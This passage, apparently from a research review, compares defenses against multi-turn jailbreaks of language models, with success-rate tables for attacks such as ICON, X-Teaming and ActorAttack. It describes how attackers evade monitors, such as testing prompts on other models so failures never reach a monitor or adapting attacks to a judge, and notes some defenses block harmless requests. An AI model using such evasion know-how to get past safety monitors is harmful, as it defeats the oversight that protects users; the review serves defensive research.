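The red-team test supports this explanation. The monitor flagged requests more often when related activity had accumulated in other sessions. This was true for attacks split across accounts and for ordinary jailbreaks disguised as programming work, which the monitor was not designed to catch. The testers kept trying variations of the same approach, so the monitor could compare a new request with several earlier ones.

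Including more of the same conversation raised the share of flagged requests only until the earlier text reached 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. Evidence from other sessions seems to have helped in a way that a longer transcript did not.

However, the test conditions may have favored memory. The testers could work in isolated copies of the system, where the clusters probably contained little besides attacks. On a commercial service, ordinary requests would enter the same clusters and weaken the signal. The testers also made far more attempts than a careful attacker would need on the service itself.

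Attackers can also refine their prompts on other models first. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to work against such prompts. This tactic would also weaken a monitor with memory, because the failed attempts would never reach it.

### Earlier defenses against other attacks

Developers of new defenses often test older ones for comparison. In *TRACE*, Miah and colleagues ran seven multi-turn attacks against six earlier defenses on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, the average share of harmless requests that the model fully answered on two false-refusal tests. All figures are percentages:

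| Defense | Lowest attack success | Highest attack success | Average | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 (ActorAttack) | 98.3 (Chain-of-Attacks) | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| STAIR | 10.0 (Crescendo, ActorAttack) | 69.2 (ICON) | 31.4 | 53.1 |
| Red Queen Guard | 9.2 (ActorAttack) | 80.0 (ICON) | 37.5 | 78.8 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 11.7 (ActorAttack) | 71.7 (X-Teaming) | 44.0 | 61.1 |
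| Training on XGuard-Train | 19.2 (ActorAttack) | 79.2 (Chain-of-Attacks) | 44.4 | 87.5 |
| Neural barrier function | 7.5 (ActorAttack, ICON) | 87.4 (Chain-of-Attacks) | 50.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 with new instructions | 20.8 (ActorAttack) | 94.2 (Chain-of-Attacks) | 55.1 | 90.3 |

A defense's result on one attack may be a poor guide to its results on others. Red Queen Guard reduced the success rate of its developers' own attack to 1.2% in their test on the same Llama model. Here the average success rate was 37.5%, and the defense barely affected ICON, a 2026 attack that succeeded on 86.7% of goals without a defense. X-Teaming also still had a 58.3% success rate after training on XGuard-Train, even though X-Teaming supplied that dataset's conversations.

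The neural barrier function's effectiveness varied even more. It nearly stopped ICON but hardly affected Chain-of-Attacks. Some of these attacks evidently stayed inside the safe region the function had learned.

The three defenses with the lowest average attack success also answered the fewest harmless requests, so some of their apparent resistance may come from a general reluctance to answer. The result is especially informative for Red Queen Guard, whose developers had not tested for false refusals.

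Gong and colleagues made a similar comparison for D-Judge, with five attacks on GPT-4o and 159 harmful goals:

| Defense | How Gong and colleagues classify it | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | single-turn guard | 40.4% |
| WildGuard | single-turn guard | 46.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | single-turn guard | 48.1% |
| Neural barrier function | multi-turn detection | 50.2% |
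| TCA | multi-turn detection | 54.2% |

The two defenses that track the conversation did worse than all three single-turn guards. So access to the history doesn't guarantee better protection if the detector interprets it poorly. But the comparison omits how many harmless requests each guard blocked, so Qwen3Guard may have done better partly because it was stricter.

Both tables come from researchers with a competing defense, who had more reason to tune their own method than the older ones. TRACE had been trained on five of the seven attacks in its comparison, and Miah and colleagues made their own adaptations of Llama Guard and the safety reminder for conversations. Gong and colleagues rebuilt all five attacks around a common procedure guided by a judge's scores, which D-Judge is designed to disrupt. D-Judge's average of 8.6% in that test is therefore weak evidence of how it performs against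 attackers who don't depend on such scores.

The tables also show different results for individual defenses. With the neural barrier function, ActorAttack's success fell from 45.0% to 7.5% in Miah and colleagues' test but only from 37.1% to 28.9% in Gong and colleagues'. The two tests used different protected models and different versions of the attack. But both groups found that every earlier defense let through a large share of attacks on average, and this shared finding is more convincing than either group's ranking of the defenses.

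Gong and colleagues also tested D-Judge against versions of X-Teaming adapted to it. Warning the attacker's judge that replies might have been rewritten left the attack's success rate at 17.0%. When the attacker continued after its judge had rated the attack a complete success, the rate rose to 30.8%. The researchers chose these adaptations themselves, and an outside attacker might find better ones.

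Even seven attacks are a small sample compared with the 45 multi-turn methods that Li and colleagues identified in their survey, whose literature search ended in August 2026. Their experiments covered only attacks within a single conversation, because they found no implementations suitable for controlled testing of attacks that branch or split a task across sessions. They call for standard implementations and datasets for these attacks, which would let researchers test defenses from different groups under the same conditions.
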